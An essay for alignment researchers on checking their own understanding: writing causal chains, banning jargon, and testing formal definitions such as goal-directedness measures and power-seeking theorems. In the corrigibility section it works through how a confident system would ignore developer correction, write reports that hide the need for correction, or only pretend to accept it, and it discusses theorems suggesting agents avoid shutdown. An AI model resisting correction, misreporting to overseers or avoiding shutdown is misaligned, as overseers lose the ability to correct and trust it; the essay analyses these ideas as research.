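In a third experiment, Meyers and colleagues used a list that mixed devices with natural phenomena, such as earthquakes, and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects Americans. Ratings again fell for things people had not explained. Those who explained how a speedometer works became more confident about speedometers but less confident about everything else on the list.

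So the rating can fall for reasons that have little to do with gaps in the idea. Some of the drop may come from answering the same question twice. People might think harder the second time, or assume that someone who repeats a question doubts their first answer. Loss of confidence also seems to spread from one subject to others. A researcher whose rating falls from 6 to 4 after writing about corrigibility may be reacting mostly to how hard it is to explain anything. The written explanation is a better guide than the rating, because it can be missing a step even if the rating has not changed.

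The general loss of confidence might be useful. Meyers and colleagues suggest that explaining an unrelated subject could lead people to question their beliefs without a confrontation, so a researcher who is protective of a favorite idea could first try to explain how a zipper works. But Meyers and colleagues suspect that the effect is short-lived, and they do not know whether it extends to subjects on which people first rate their understanding afterwards.

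### Why researchers may be more exposed

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2015) found that more educated people overrated how well they could explain topics related to their own field of study, but judged this accurately for topics that were merely familiar. When they wrote full explanations of topics related to their field, they discovered limits they had not expected. Fisher and Keil suggest that people do not realize how much detail they have forgotten.

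Alignment researchers will mostly use the check within their own field, so the second result is the one that applies to them. Someone who worked through a paper on corrigibility three years ago may remember following every step but be unable to reproduce any of them now. They can reread the paper. But researchers may also feel that they once knew steps nobody has ever worked out, and in that case there is no paper to reread.

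The people in Keil's experiments who overrated their knowledge of zippers later read an expert's explanation and could see what they had left out. Scientists working on an open question have no such explanation to read, which is one reason Ylikoski thinks they are in a harder position. They also get little training in writing explanations. Journals have detailed guidelines for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which tend to appear in the discussion section, often in vague terms.

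Scientists also rely on what other people understand, which they can't judge from their own feeling of understanding. Zeveney and Marsh found signs that people confuse their own understanding with other people's. People who thought society understood a disorder well also tended to rate their own understanding higher, although the correlation was modest (about 0.3 before they explained anything) and does not show which belief influenced the other. On average, people recognized that society understands mental disorders less well than devices. They still overrated their own understanding of the disorders, but by less than they did with devices. Knowing that the field is immature may therefore give alignment researchers some protection against overrating their own understanding, but probably not enough.

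Researchers can also give themselves credit for explanations they don't have yet. Scientists judge theories partly by what they expect them to achieve, and Ylikoski points out that it is easy to judge one's own theory by its promise and its rivals by what they have achieved so far. Someone who cannot yet use a definition of agency to predict anything may rate their understanding as if they could, because they expect to be able to next year. To avoid this, they have to write down the explanation they can give today.

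Keil and his colleagues experimented on ordinary people and avoided discussing scientists, but Keil has since moved towards Ylikoski's view. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) mentions recent suggestions that scientists may not be so different from laypeople. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. They try to show this with methods that most scientists consider simple, such as averages and straight-line fits.

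One of their examples is a good diagnostic question for anyone who thinks they understand averages, because someone can use averages every day and still be unable to answer it. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking families both in Quebec (1.80 compared with 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 compared with 1.97). How could French-speaking families have had fewer children on average in Canada as a whole (1.85 compared with 1.95)? About 85% of them lived in Quebec, where both groups had smaller families, while about 94% of English-speaking families lived elsewhere.

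Shiffrin and colleagues rely on examples and their own experience, so their essay makes it more plausible that scientists have the illusion too, but doesn't measure how common it is. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists generally have it, because every explanation of a complex world is incomplete and scientists who try to falsify their theories can be well aware of that. This seems right, and researchers should interpret the result of the check with it in mind, since they will always find gaps if they keep asking questions, just as anyone who explains water in terms of molecules can then ask what molecules are. They can sensibly stop when more detail would no longer change what they expect the system to do.

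### The check applied to corrigibility

The claim that a corrigible system would accept correction sounds almost too obvious to examine, given what "corrigible" means. A researcher might rate their understanding of it at 6 out of 7.

The instructions that Meyers and colleagues gave their participants are a good model for the next part. They asked for an account of "how each step causes the next step in one continuous chain", and they fixed the beginning and end of the chain. For a quartz watch, it ran from the moment the second hand moves to the moment it moves again. For corrigibility, it could run from the moment the developers realize that a system has the wrong goal to the moment it is running with a different one. The researcher might write:

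1. The developers see that the system is pursuing something they did not intend, and tell it to stop so that they can change its goal.
2. The system recognizes this as a correction.
3. The system is not sure what the developers want, so it treats the correction as evidence that its plan was bad.
4. It therefore expects stopping to be better than carrying on.
5. It stops, and the developers change its goal.

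This reads well, and a researcher who stopped here might even raise their rating. They now need diagnostic questions, and the most useful ones are about what would happen if part of the chain were different, because someone who has only a phrase for part of the mechanism can't answer them.

If the developers rely on the system's own reports to see that its goal is wrong, the system could write reports that never give them a reason to correct it. It would then never resist correction, but only because nobody tried to correct it. The researcher has to decide whether to call such a system corrigible, and may conclude that the chain should have started earlier, with how the developers find out that the goal is wrong.

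The system needs some way of telling which orders count as corrections, because two developers might give contradictory orders, or an intruder might send an order in a developer's name. But if the system decides this for itself, it could dismiss an unwelcome order as a mistake and still accept everything it recognizes as a correction.

To see what happens as the system becomes more certain about what the developers want, suppose it cares only about what is good for them. In this example, with invented numbers, a good plan is worth 10 to them, a bad plan −10 and stopping 0. The developers always stop bad plans, but they also stop 5% of good plans by mistake.

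If the system thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being good, carrying on regardless is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting the developers decide is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 = 5.7, so the system has good reason to accept correction. If it is 99% sure the plan is good, carrying on is worth 9.8 and letting the developers decide is worth only about 9.4, so by its own estimate it does better to ignore them. With these numbers, ignoring the developers becomes the better option when the system's confidence exceeds about 95%.

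So under the mechanism the researcher wrote down, the system will accept correction while it is unsure and resist once it is confident, even if it is wrong. But developers would most need to correct the system when it was confident and wrong. The researcher had not noticed this problem when the claim seemed clear, although their own explanation already contained all the information they needed.

Ylikoski also recommends stating what one wants to explain as a contrast, which makes the question more specific. For example, a system might accept a correction rather than openly resist it because it expects open resistance to fail. But that would not explain why it accepts the correction rather than only pretending to. A researcher who asks only why the system accepts correction may answer the easier question and believe they have answered both.

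A writer on the website Meaningness had a similar experience with can openers. Their explanation of how one works got some details wrong and left out significant parts. They also discovered that two ordinary types, which they had used countless times, worked on completely different principles. They had never noticed because people use both types the same way. Their rating of their original understanding fell from 6 to 3. Two AI systems could likewise accept the same corrections for different reasons, and their developers might not find out until those reasons led the systems to behave differently.

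When the researcher rates their understanding again, they might still give themselves a 6 for what people mean by "corrigible" but only a 2 for what would make a system corrigible. The original sentence mixed a definition with a causal claim. By definition, a corrigible system accepts correction, and much of the feeling of clarity came from that definition. The researcher had hardly begun to explain what would cause a system to behave that way.

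But they can now say that a system has a reason to let its developers stop it if it is unsure whether its plan is good and trusts them to judge. Though this claim is much narrower than the one they started with, they can explain why it holds and, in a simple case, how confident in its plan the system would have to be for the claim to fail.

The check would have worked less well if the researcher had covered a gap with a word, for example by writing that the system's "deference" makes it stop. The chain would then have had a cause in the right place and might have looked complete. Ylikoski suggests reconstructing explanations as deductive arguments to bring out their hidden assumptions, but warns that this does not help with such filler terms. Restating the idea without its special vocabulary is a better way to find them. Psychologists who study jargon have borrowed the same before-and-after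 ratings.

### Explanations that are complete but false

Some people, like Faraday, will fail this check even though they are right, so a failed attempt does not show that the idea is wrong. It is still a reason not to build on the idea or ask others to accept it yet.

A false theory can also pass this test. A capable follower of Ptolemy could have written out, step by step, how the planets move around the earth and answered a long series of questions about it. They would then have had good reason to rate their own understanding highly.

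Reading someone else's explanation is riskier still. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. A researcher should therefore write their own chain of steps before reading one by a colleague or an AI model. Otherwise they may find the other version easy to follow and conclude that they could have written it.

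Someone can calculate the right answer and still explain it badly. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, worked out whether a player is most likely to throw at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly found that six dice give the best chance (about 67%, compared with 62% for twelve and 60% for eighteen). But his explanation was that a player with six dice wins with any six, while a player with twelve can throw a six and still lose.

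This explanation sounds complete and each part of it is true, but it does not mention how often a die shows a six, so it should work equally well for loaded dice. Suppose the dice show a six half the time. The player with six dice then has a 98.4% chance of throwing at least one six, and the player with twelve has a 99.7% chance of throwing at least two, so twelve dice are better. Trying Newton's explanation on loaded dice would therefore have revealed a mistake that a reader who only looked for missing steps could easily have overlooked.

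## Restating an idea without its special vocabulary

Someone who writes that a system stops because of its "deference" has named the behavior without giving its cause. Molière mocked this kind of explanation in a 1673 play. A medical student says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", which only means a sleep-inducing power, and his examiners are delighted. An obvious remedy is to ban the word and see what is left of the explanation. Psychologists have measured how much such words add to an empty explanation, and their results help show when a researcher needs this remedy.

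### How jargon covers a gap

People tend to find a poor explanation more satisfying if it contains technical terms, even ones they don't understand. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments on this with 6,698 people. In the first, people read explanations of unfamiliar phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed, and rated how satisfying they were from 1 to 7. Some explanations were circular, little more than a restatement that crushing the candy can produce visible light. Others added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". Two further experiments used better explanations, which gave part or all of the mechanism.

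| Explanation | Average satisfaction in plain words | Change when jargon was added | Change when jargon replaced plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Part of the mechanism | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Every step | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Adding jargon to circular explanations raised their ratings about 40% of the way to that of a complete explanation. Adding it to better explanations made no detectable difference, and people liked those explanations less when jargon replaced plain words. But people did not find the circular explanations any easier to understand with jargon in them, and found them harder to understand when it replaced plain words.

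Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. In a later experiment, people did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but that can't be the whole reason it makes circular explanations more satisfying, because it also made the sources of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying. The jargon still worked when the experimenters replaced "hydrolysis" with the invented word "dryholysis", so people don't need to learn anything from the terms to find a circular explanation more satisfying.

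The effect weakened after people tried to explain the phenomena themselves, as in the exercise of writing out a mechanism. They then rated circular explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower than before and those without it 0.13 points higher, which reduced the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to about 0.5.

Most people could not reproduce the jargon they had read. In a subsample who wrote good explanations, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Among people who left the jargon out, predictions made before writing barely correlated with how highly others rated their explanations (0.06). Predictions made after writing were slightly better (0.16). Raters gave explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points more than those written after reading an explanation in plain words. A reviewer can therefore be as easily swayed by a technical term as the person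 who used it.

### Why a name can sound like a cause

Even a single invented name can make an explanation more satisfying. *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three experiments with 160 people each. In one of the stories, Randy takes a valuable painting from the office after a co-worker jokingly tells him to. Some people read that he did it because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others read the same explanation with the tendency named "Depathapy". The explanation's average rating was 3.40 without the name and 4.40 with it.

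In the second experiment, both versions said Randy had a condition, and the name still raised ratings (4.39 compared with 3.58). In the third, both versions said the condition caused his tendency. The ratings were 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giffin and colleagues conclude that a name leads people to infer an underlying cause, so it adds little once the explanation says there is one.

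The medieval scholars whom Molière mocked thought that terms like "dormitive virtue" referred to real powers inside things. On that reading, his student's answer is a little less foolish, because it makes the substantive and true claim that the cause is in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations. But it doesn't identify the cause. Similarly, an alignment researcher who attributes a failure to a system's "goals" may be right that something inside the system is responsible and still have no idea what it is.

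A replication with 314 Russian participants, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), also found that the name made explanations more satisfying. But the people who saw it were no more likely to believe that everyone with the tendency shared a common cause, which counts somewhat against the original interpretation. The replication suggests instead that people use a name to work out what kind of thing they are dealing with. When 133 students recalled the stories a week later, those who had seen the name tended to forget it, but they used words such as "disease" and "kleptomania". Similarly, someone who reads that an AI system is "scheming" may fill in the rest from what they know about human schemers, before anyone has shown that the system resembles one.

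### Labels that everyone uses

Alignment researchers mostly use terms their colleagues also use, and this shared use can make an empty term more convincing. In 2018 Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman found that people think a label explains more if a community commonly uses it, even when it conveys no information. In two of their experiments, most participants could not report that common use had affected their judgment.

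Most studies of jargon and labels test laypeople, and researchers might reasonably expect to do better. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, 2020) therefore included mental health professionals. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and one of them answers, "Because he has perreptophobia." Some participants read that mental health experts had accepted this name, and others read that the two colleagues had made it up. Both groups read that nobody knew anything else about perreptophobia, so the answer was equally uninformative.

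Laypeople thought that the accepted name answered the question better. In a second experiment, they read that a group of symptoms occurred together by accident, but they were still more inclined to believe the symptoms had a common cause when the group had a widely used name.

The professionals generally gave uninformative labels low ratings, but they too preferred the commonly used ones. The evidence for this preference is modest, with a p-value of 0.039. If common use made no difference, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 4% of the time. Drawing attention to what the experimenters were varying did not help laypeople, but it removed the professionals' preference, which is encouraging for a check that works by drawing attention to a term.

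Who uses a label may also matter. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) found that Americans who support a party rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party's supporters commonly used its label, and as more persuasive if their own party's supporters did. Alignment has rival schools with their own vocabularies, so a researcher could overlook their own school's terms while checking those of others.

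### How well these findings hold up

In 2016, psychologists reported that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. They called this the reductive allure effect. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists thought, or may be changing over time.

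An earlier replication failed too, according to FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications. But that replication also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, which had been a strong effect in the original study, so it may not have been sensitive enough to detect much.

There is better evidence for a related effect, in which irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of human behavior more convincing. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own preregistered study of 430 people, the neuroscience mainly raised the ratings given by people with less expertise. Experts rated bad explanations lower when neuroscience was included.

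However, expertise did not make people significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones, so an expert who is not swayed by irrelevant brain science may still accept a circular explanation. The bad explanations only restated the finding, yet some experienced academics rated them +2 or +3 on a scale from −3 to +3.

The failure to replicate the reductive allure effect doesn't refute Cruz and Lombrozo's finding, since they used terms from the relevant field and placed them where a mechanism was missing. But it is a reason not to rely on the exact size of their effect, particularly for specialists. Cruz and Lombrozo expect that better-informed or more skeptical readers might respond differently. It would be wrong to apply the numbers directly to alignment researchers, but the studies do give those researchers a reason to examine what their own terms add to an explanation.

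### Banning the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes the problem in *Fake Explanations* with a story about a physics class. An instructor shows students a metal plate beside a hot radiator. The side near the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. When the instructor asks why, one student suggests "heat conduction". The instructor had turned the plate around just before the class came in. Heat conduction would normally make the near side warmer. If the student would also use the phrase to explain the opposite, they can't use it to predict which side will be warmer, and could just as well have said "magic".

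Yudkowsky's *Taboo Your Words* takes its remedy from a party game in which players describe something without using certain words. Suppose Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. If neither may use the word "sound", Albert says the tree causes vibrations in the air, and Barry says nobody has an experience of hearing. They turn out to agree about everything that happens in the forest.

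Banning a term can also reveal a disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term, they might find that their predictions were quite different.

A researcher takes a sentence that seems to explain something and rewrites it without the special term, its synonyms, or a new word invented to replace it. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* compares this to what philosophers call unpacking, or breaking a term into its components. The new sentence should describe what someone could observe, or the parts of a mechanism and what they do. The researcher then checks whether it adds anything to the fact it was supposed to explain. A colleague who uses the term should rewrite the same sentence separately, because two people working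 together will probably settle on one meaning before noticing that they used the term differently.

In *Thought-Terminating Jargon*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from school debating. Debaters often argued that nuclear deterrence could fail because of "miscalculation". The blogger had said this many times before realizing they had no idea what anyone would be miscalculating. They would have noticed this at once if they had tried to make the argument without the word.

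The experiments support this check only indirectly. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to explain things or answer questions, but did not forbid any words. The closest evidence is that people who dropped the jargon became slightly better at predicting how others would rate their explanations.

### "Inner alignment" in other words

"Inner alignment" is a good term to restate because alignment researchers use it often and have published several attempts to settle what it means. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Developers train a system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure. The paper considers a trained system that itself searches for actions that score well on a measure of its own. The inner alignment problem is to make the system's measure match the developers'.

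Other researchers have in mind the broader problem of a system that behaves well in training and then competently does something else in new situations. In a 2021 discussion of the terminology, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco distinguished an approach focused on a system's objective from one focused on how its behavior generalizes.

Suppose two researchers agree that a system is "inner aligned", and then each tries to restate the claim without the words "aligned", "objective", "goal" or "wants". The first writes, "The system compares possible actions by predicting their results and scoring them, and its scores agree with the ones we used in training." The second writes, "In situations unlike those in training, the system still does what we would have scored highly."

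Either claim can be true without the other. A system whose scores for actions agree with the developers' may still act badly in a new situation because it predicts the results wrongly. Another system may act well in every new situation without comparing actions at all. To check their claims, the first researcher would examine the inside of the system, and the second would test it in new situations.

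An experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how the two researchers could also seem to disagree. The team trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The second researcher would call this a failure of inner alignment. The first would say that nobody can tell yet, since the agent may have learned to run right and jump over obstacles without scoring its options. Like Albert and Barry, the two researchers would still agree about what the agent did.

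The explanation "The agent ran past the coin because of an inner alignment failure" has a different meaning in each researcher's sense of the term. In the second researcher's sense, it means that the agent did something other than collect the coin because it does something other than collect the coin in new situations, which is as circular as the dormitive virtue. In the first researcher's sense, it means that the agent compares possible results and scores reaching the end higher than collecting the coin, a claim that could be false and could be investigated. A person who moves between the two senses can defend the explanation with evidence for the weaker claim while feeling that they have understood the stronger one.

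Hubinger separated the two ideas in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which keeps "inner alignment" for systems that search and calls the broader idea "objective robustness". It also changes the original definition, which required the two measures to match. Under the new definition, they can differ as long as a system that did perfectly by its own measure would do nothing bad by the developers' measure.

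This is real progress, because the two researchers can now say which claim they are making. But the definition of objective robustness relies on a system's "behavioral objective", roughly the objective that its behavior appears to pursue. To restate that without the word "objective", one has to say which measure the system appears to be maximizing, and any behavior scores perfectly on some measure. This is the same difficulty as with "some utility function". The narrower idea holds up better, although researchers still need a way to tell whether a system is searching.

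### When a technical term is worth keeping

A term can also stand for a lot of knowledge. The physicist in *Fake Explanations* could measure the temperature at several points on the plate, apply the equations of heat conduction, and work out that somebody had turned it around a few minutes earlier. A comment under the essay points out that the phrase "heat conduction" can bring these equations to mind for someone who knows them but mean nothing to someone who doesn't. So the check applies to a person's use of a term, and its result can differ between people who use the same term.

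Restating an idea in plain words often loses precision. Many people restate a p-value of 0.039 as "there is a 4% chance that the result is due to chance". This is easy to understand but wrong, because the p-value is calculated by assuming there is no effect, so it can't be the probability that there is no effect. The correct restatement is longer and clumsier, and people tend to drop the necessary condition "if there is no effect".

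Everyday words can also bring in assumptions. "The AI really wants what we want" contains no jargon, but it is a worse account of inner alignment than either researcher's sentence, because "wants" suggests a humanlike mind and hides the difference between the two sentences. A researcher restating an alignment concept should therefore avoid ordinary psychological words as well as technical ones.

The restatement doesn't have to be short or suitable for a beginner. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog rejects the saying, usually attributed to Richard Feynman, that people understand something only if they can explain it to a five-year-old, because some arguments are too hard for a five-year-old. Bentham's Bulldog also warns that people who ignore every consideration they grasp only vaguely would be stuck with whatever is easiest to understand.

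Even a name that explains very little can be worth learning. *The Value of Learning Names* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, defends teaching children that things fall because of gravity. A child who learns this can't use it to calculate anything, but can look the word up, and may later learn that gravity also keeps the moon in its orbit. The term "inner alignment" has been similarly useful because it gave people a name under which to collect examples and argue about definitions, but it would be a mistake to treat the name as an explanation.

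A researcher can test whether a term is useful or empty by asking what they would have said if the result had been the opposite. If they would have used the same term, it doesn't explain the result. Someone who understands heat conduction, by contrast, would be surprised by the cool side of the plate and would suspect that something had happened to the plate. The researcher can also ask whether the term lets them work out anything they didn't put into it, as the equations let the physicist work out when the plate had moved.

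Sometimes a researcher can't explain a term in plain words but believes someone else can. This is often reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that people may treat jargon as a placeholder for knowledge experts have, and a reader who has never heard of hydrolysis can rely on chemists to know what it is. But the researcher should be able to say where the knowledge is, such as in a particular proof or experiment, and then check. In a field without settled concepts, they may find that everyone who uses the term is relying on someone else to understand it.

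A term can fail this check and still be meaningful. Few people could explain "red" without using other color words, but they can sort red objects from green ones and agree about the results. If a researcher can't restate a term but can reliably sort new cases with it, and colleagues sort them the same way, the term probably refers to something real that the researcher can't yet put into words.

An idea can be restated without its special vocabulary and still be false. Physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether could have described it as a substance that fills space and carries light much as air carries sound. Their descriptions would probably have been similar, and the idea even made testable predictions.

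## Checking an elegant framing or formal definition against its subject

A researcher can master a mathematical definition without learning much about the thing they wanted to define, even though its terms, unlike jargon, have exact meanings and anyone can check what follows from them. Ylikoski lists this among seven possible sources of illusory understanding in science. Scientists often study things they can reach only through a theory, and learning its mathematics and modeling assumptions takes a lot of work. Someone who has done that work understands the theory, and can easily mistake that for understanding the subject.

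Someone can reason correctly from a theory and build models with it without being able to predict, control or explain what it describes. For example, a researcher might define agency and prove ten theorems about the definition in a month. The theorems could all be correct even if the definition leaves out whatever made agency worth defining.

Elegance probably makes this mistake easier. In 2008, Rolf Reber and two colleagues showed people additions made of dot patterns and asked them to decide quickly whether each was correct. They accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect additions when the patterns were symmetrical, so symmetry can't simply have helped them calculate. The study tested snap judgments about dots, so it provides little evidence of how strongly elegance sways a researcher who has weeks to think.

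### A definition of goal-directedness

In 2021, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed a way to measure how goal-directed a system is from its complete behavior, meaning everything it would do from every starting point in a finite set of environments. A candidate goal specified which states to reach in each environment, and its description had to be shorter than the system's own program. This requirement ruled out "goals" that merely list wherever the system ends up, which avoided the problem that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function.

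Each candidate goal then received four scores between 0 and 1. The first measured the goal's complexity. The second measured how often the system reached the goal, with a deduction if random actions would reach it easily. The third compared the system's speed with the fastest possible. The fourth, which Shimi called explainability, measured how closely the system's choices matched those that a system trained to pursue the goal would favor.

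Shimi called these scores "sufficient statistics", a term for a summary that keeps all the information in the data that is relevant to some question. For example, the number of heads and the number of tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias, because the order of the results adds no information. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Shimi had given reasons why each score was relevant to goal-directedness but had not argued that nothing else could be relevant.

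Wentworth also thought the formulas were ad hoc, and gave explainability as an example. To calculate it, Shimi took the value of the best action for the goal, subtracted the value of the action the system chose, and divided the result by the value of the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8, a shortfall of 20%. Adding 90 to the value of every action doesn't change the goal, which still favors the same actions by the same margins. But the two actions are now worth 100 and 98, so the same choice has a shortfall of only 2% and appears to follow the goal ten times more closely.

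Fixing this formula would not have answered the broader objection. Wentworth argued that if several formulas give different results but all seem to express an idea equally well, the researcher doesn't yet understand the idea well enough to choose between them. Shimi's definition left other choices unresolved, including how to set two adjustable numbers. Another reader could not see how the scores related to the danger that a system would turn against people, which was the reason for studying goal-directedness. Shimi suggested that a system might be riskier if it reached one goal far more reliably than any other, but had mostly left such connections for later.

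Shimi first replied that the claim of sufficiency was useful for further research even though nobody could prove it. After a private conversation with Wentworth, Shimi agreed with the objection and compared the reasons for a definition to a set of equations. If the equations have many solutions, it is misleading to pick one and call it *the* solution. Shimi later publicly called the episode a mistake, and also withdrew an earlier argument that one could clarify goal-directedness without looking at what the concept was for.

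Shimi warned of two traps based on this experience. A researcher who is uncomfortable with vague discussion may rush to a mathematical definition and then study the definition without thoroughly checking that it fits the original idea. Even a researcher who avoids this may judge the definition by mathematical standards, such as sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi observed that most good formal work on alignment concepts needs only basic tools, such as graphs and probabilities. Shimi also noted that an elegant definition that loses a crucial detail is at best a simplified version of the concept.

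### Testing a definition against several uses

Wentworth's alternative is to start with one intended use of the concept and define the concept for that use alone. The researcher then repeats this for other uses, applying what they have learned, and tries to combine the definitions at the end. Wentworth doesn't expect good results from fewer than three uses and compares the process to locating a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. The uses should be as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same concept, because a flaw in the definition may go unnoticed in two similar uses.

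The idea of how much one thing tells you about another is good to practice on because it has well-known formal definitions. In *Why Agent Foundations*, Wentworth imagines engineers who don't want a device's stray radio signals to reveal its internal state. They might design it so that the signals have zero correlation with that state. But suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the state is 0.

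Claude Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, does detect this leak. Here it is about 0.92 bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If it were zero, no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything from the signal. These results don't establish that Shannon's formula is what people mean by one thing telling them about another.

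A second use is protecting messages from codebreakers who have ordinary computers. An encrypted message can have high mutual information with the original and still be useless to anyone without the key, because extracting the information would take far too long. Here, high mutual information indicates a leak that makes no practical difference.

The third use is estimating a quantity. Suppose someone has to guess a whole number from 1 to 10 and wants to be close. Learning whether it is even gives them one bit, and so does learning whether it is greater than 5. With no information, their best guess has an average squared error of 8.25. Knowing whether the number is even reduces this only to 8, while knowing whether it is greater than 5 reduces it to 2. Mutual information is the same for both facts because it doesn't measure how close a guess is.

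So the original phrase covers at least three questions: what someone could learn in principle, what they could work out in practice, and how much it would help them. A researcher who had considered only the radio signals would have had a precise definition, a correct theorem and good reason to feel the matter was settled. Combining the definitions may be impossible, in which case it is better to keep several than to treat one as covering the whole phrase.

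The researcher should also ask whether the reasons for a definition favor it over the alternatives. Variance, the usual measure of spread in statistics, can look as arbitrary as Shimi's formulas because it averages the squared distances from the mean rather than the distances themselves. One good reason to square the distances comes from adding up many independent quantities. Take one quantity that is always 1 or −1 with equal chances, and another that is usually 0 but has a one-in-eight chance of being 4 and the same chance of being −4. Both are 1 away from their mean on average, but their variances are 1 and 4. If you add up a hundred independent copies of each, the second total will typically stray twice as far from its mean as the first. You can predict this from the variances but not from the average distances, which are equal. That is a strong reason to use variance for totals, though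 not necessarily for everything else.

This procedure is based on a few researchers' experience rather than on experiments. It also fails easily, because someone who likes a definition will tend to think of uses for which it works. A colleague who dislikes the definition may choose better test cases.

Since Shimi's attempt, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) have proposed another formal measure of goal-directedness, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and proved that it meets several stated requirements. This makes the measure's purpose clearer, but the requirements settle the definition only if no other measure meets them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind definitions based on a system's behavior and those based on its internal workings, and finds conceptual and technical problems with both kinds.

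### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner's theorems about power are harder to assess than Shimi's formulas, which had visible flaws. Turner's mathematics is correct, so the question is what we can learn from it about AI systems. Several writers had argued that advanced AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace this intuition with a formal theory.

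Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. The power of a state is roughly the reward that an agent with an optimal policy could expect to collect from there on, averaged over the reward functions it might have. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, states that leave more options open tend to have more power, and most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

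"Most" here means most of the ways to arrange a given set of rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three other states, and can stay in any of the four forever. Each state has a different reward, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so it should go to the state with the highest reward. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other three quarters. Turner's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), reaches the same fraction as a minimum in a slightly more complicated example. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

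In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions. This is a count of reward functions. It leaves open which reward function developers will choose, whether training will find an optimal policy, and whether the trained system will be trying to get reward at all. But the phrase "tend to" makes it sound like a forecast, because in ordinary English, systems that tend to seek power usually do seek it.

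The original work itself partly extended the theory to real systems. The thesis treats optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize highly intelligent agents. The first paper suggested that agents of the kind it studied would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Readers also applied the theory to real systems. One reported often sending researchers at DeepMind to the paper to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all pursue power.

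*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems do not support such predictions. One of Thorstad's objections concerns how the model represents shutdown. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in the small example with seven harmless states, each a slightly different way of doing nothing important, where the agent can stay forever. The agent can now end up in ten states, and a harmless one has the highest reward in 70% of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, agents should now tend to choose a harmless state. Thorstad calls his version of this harmless region Dreamland.

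If the theorems are a guide to what real agents will do, developers could apparently make those agents safe by adding a Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would see that the harmless states are much alike and value them similarly. This is a good reply, but it makes behavior depend on what the agent actually values, and we can't learn that by counting possible reward functions. Shimi's explainability score had a similar problem, because changing how the formula represented a goal changed the result even though the goal stayed the same. A researcher can look for such problems by changing a part of the formalism that should make no difference to the subject and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

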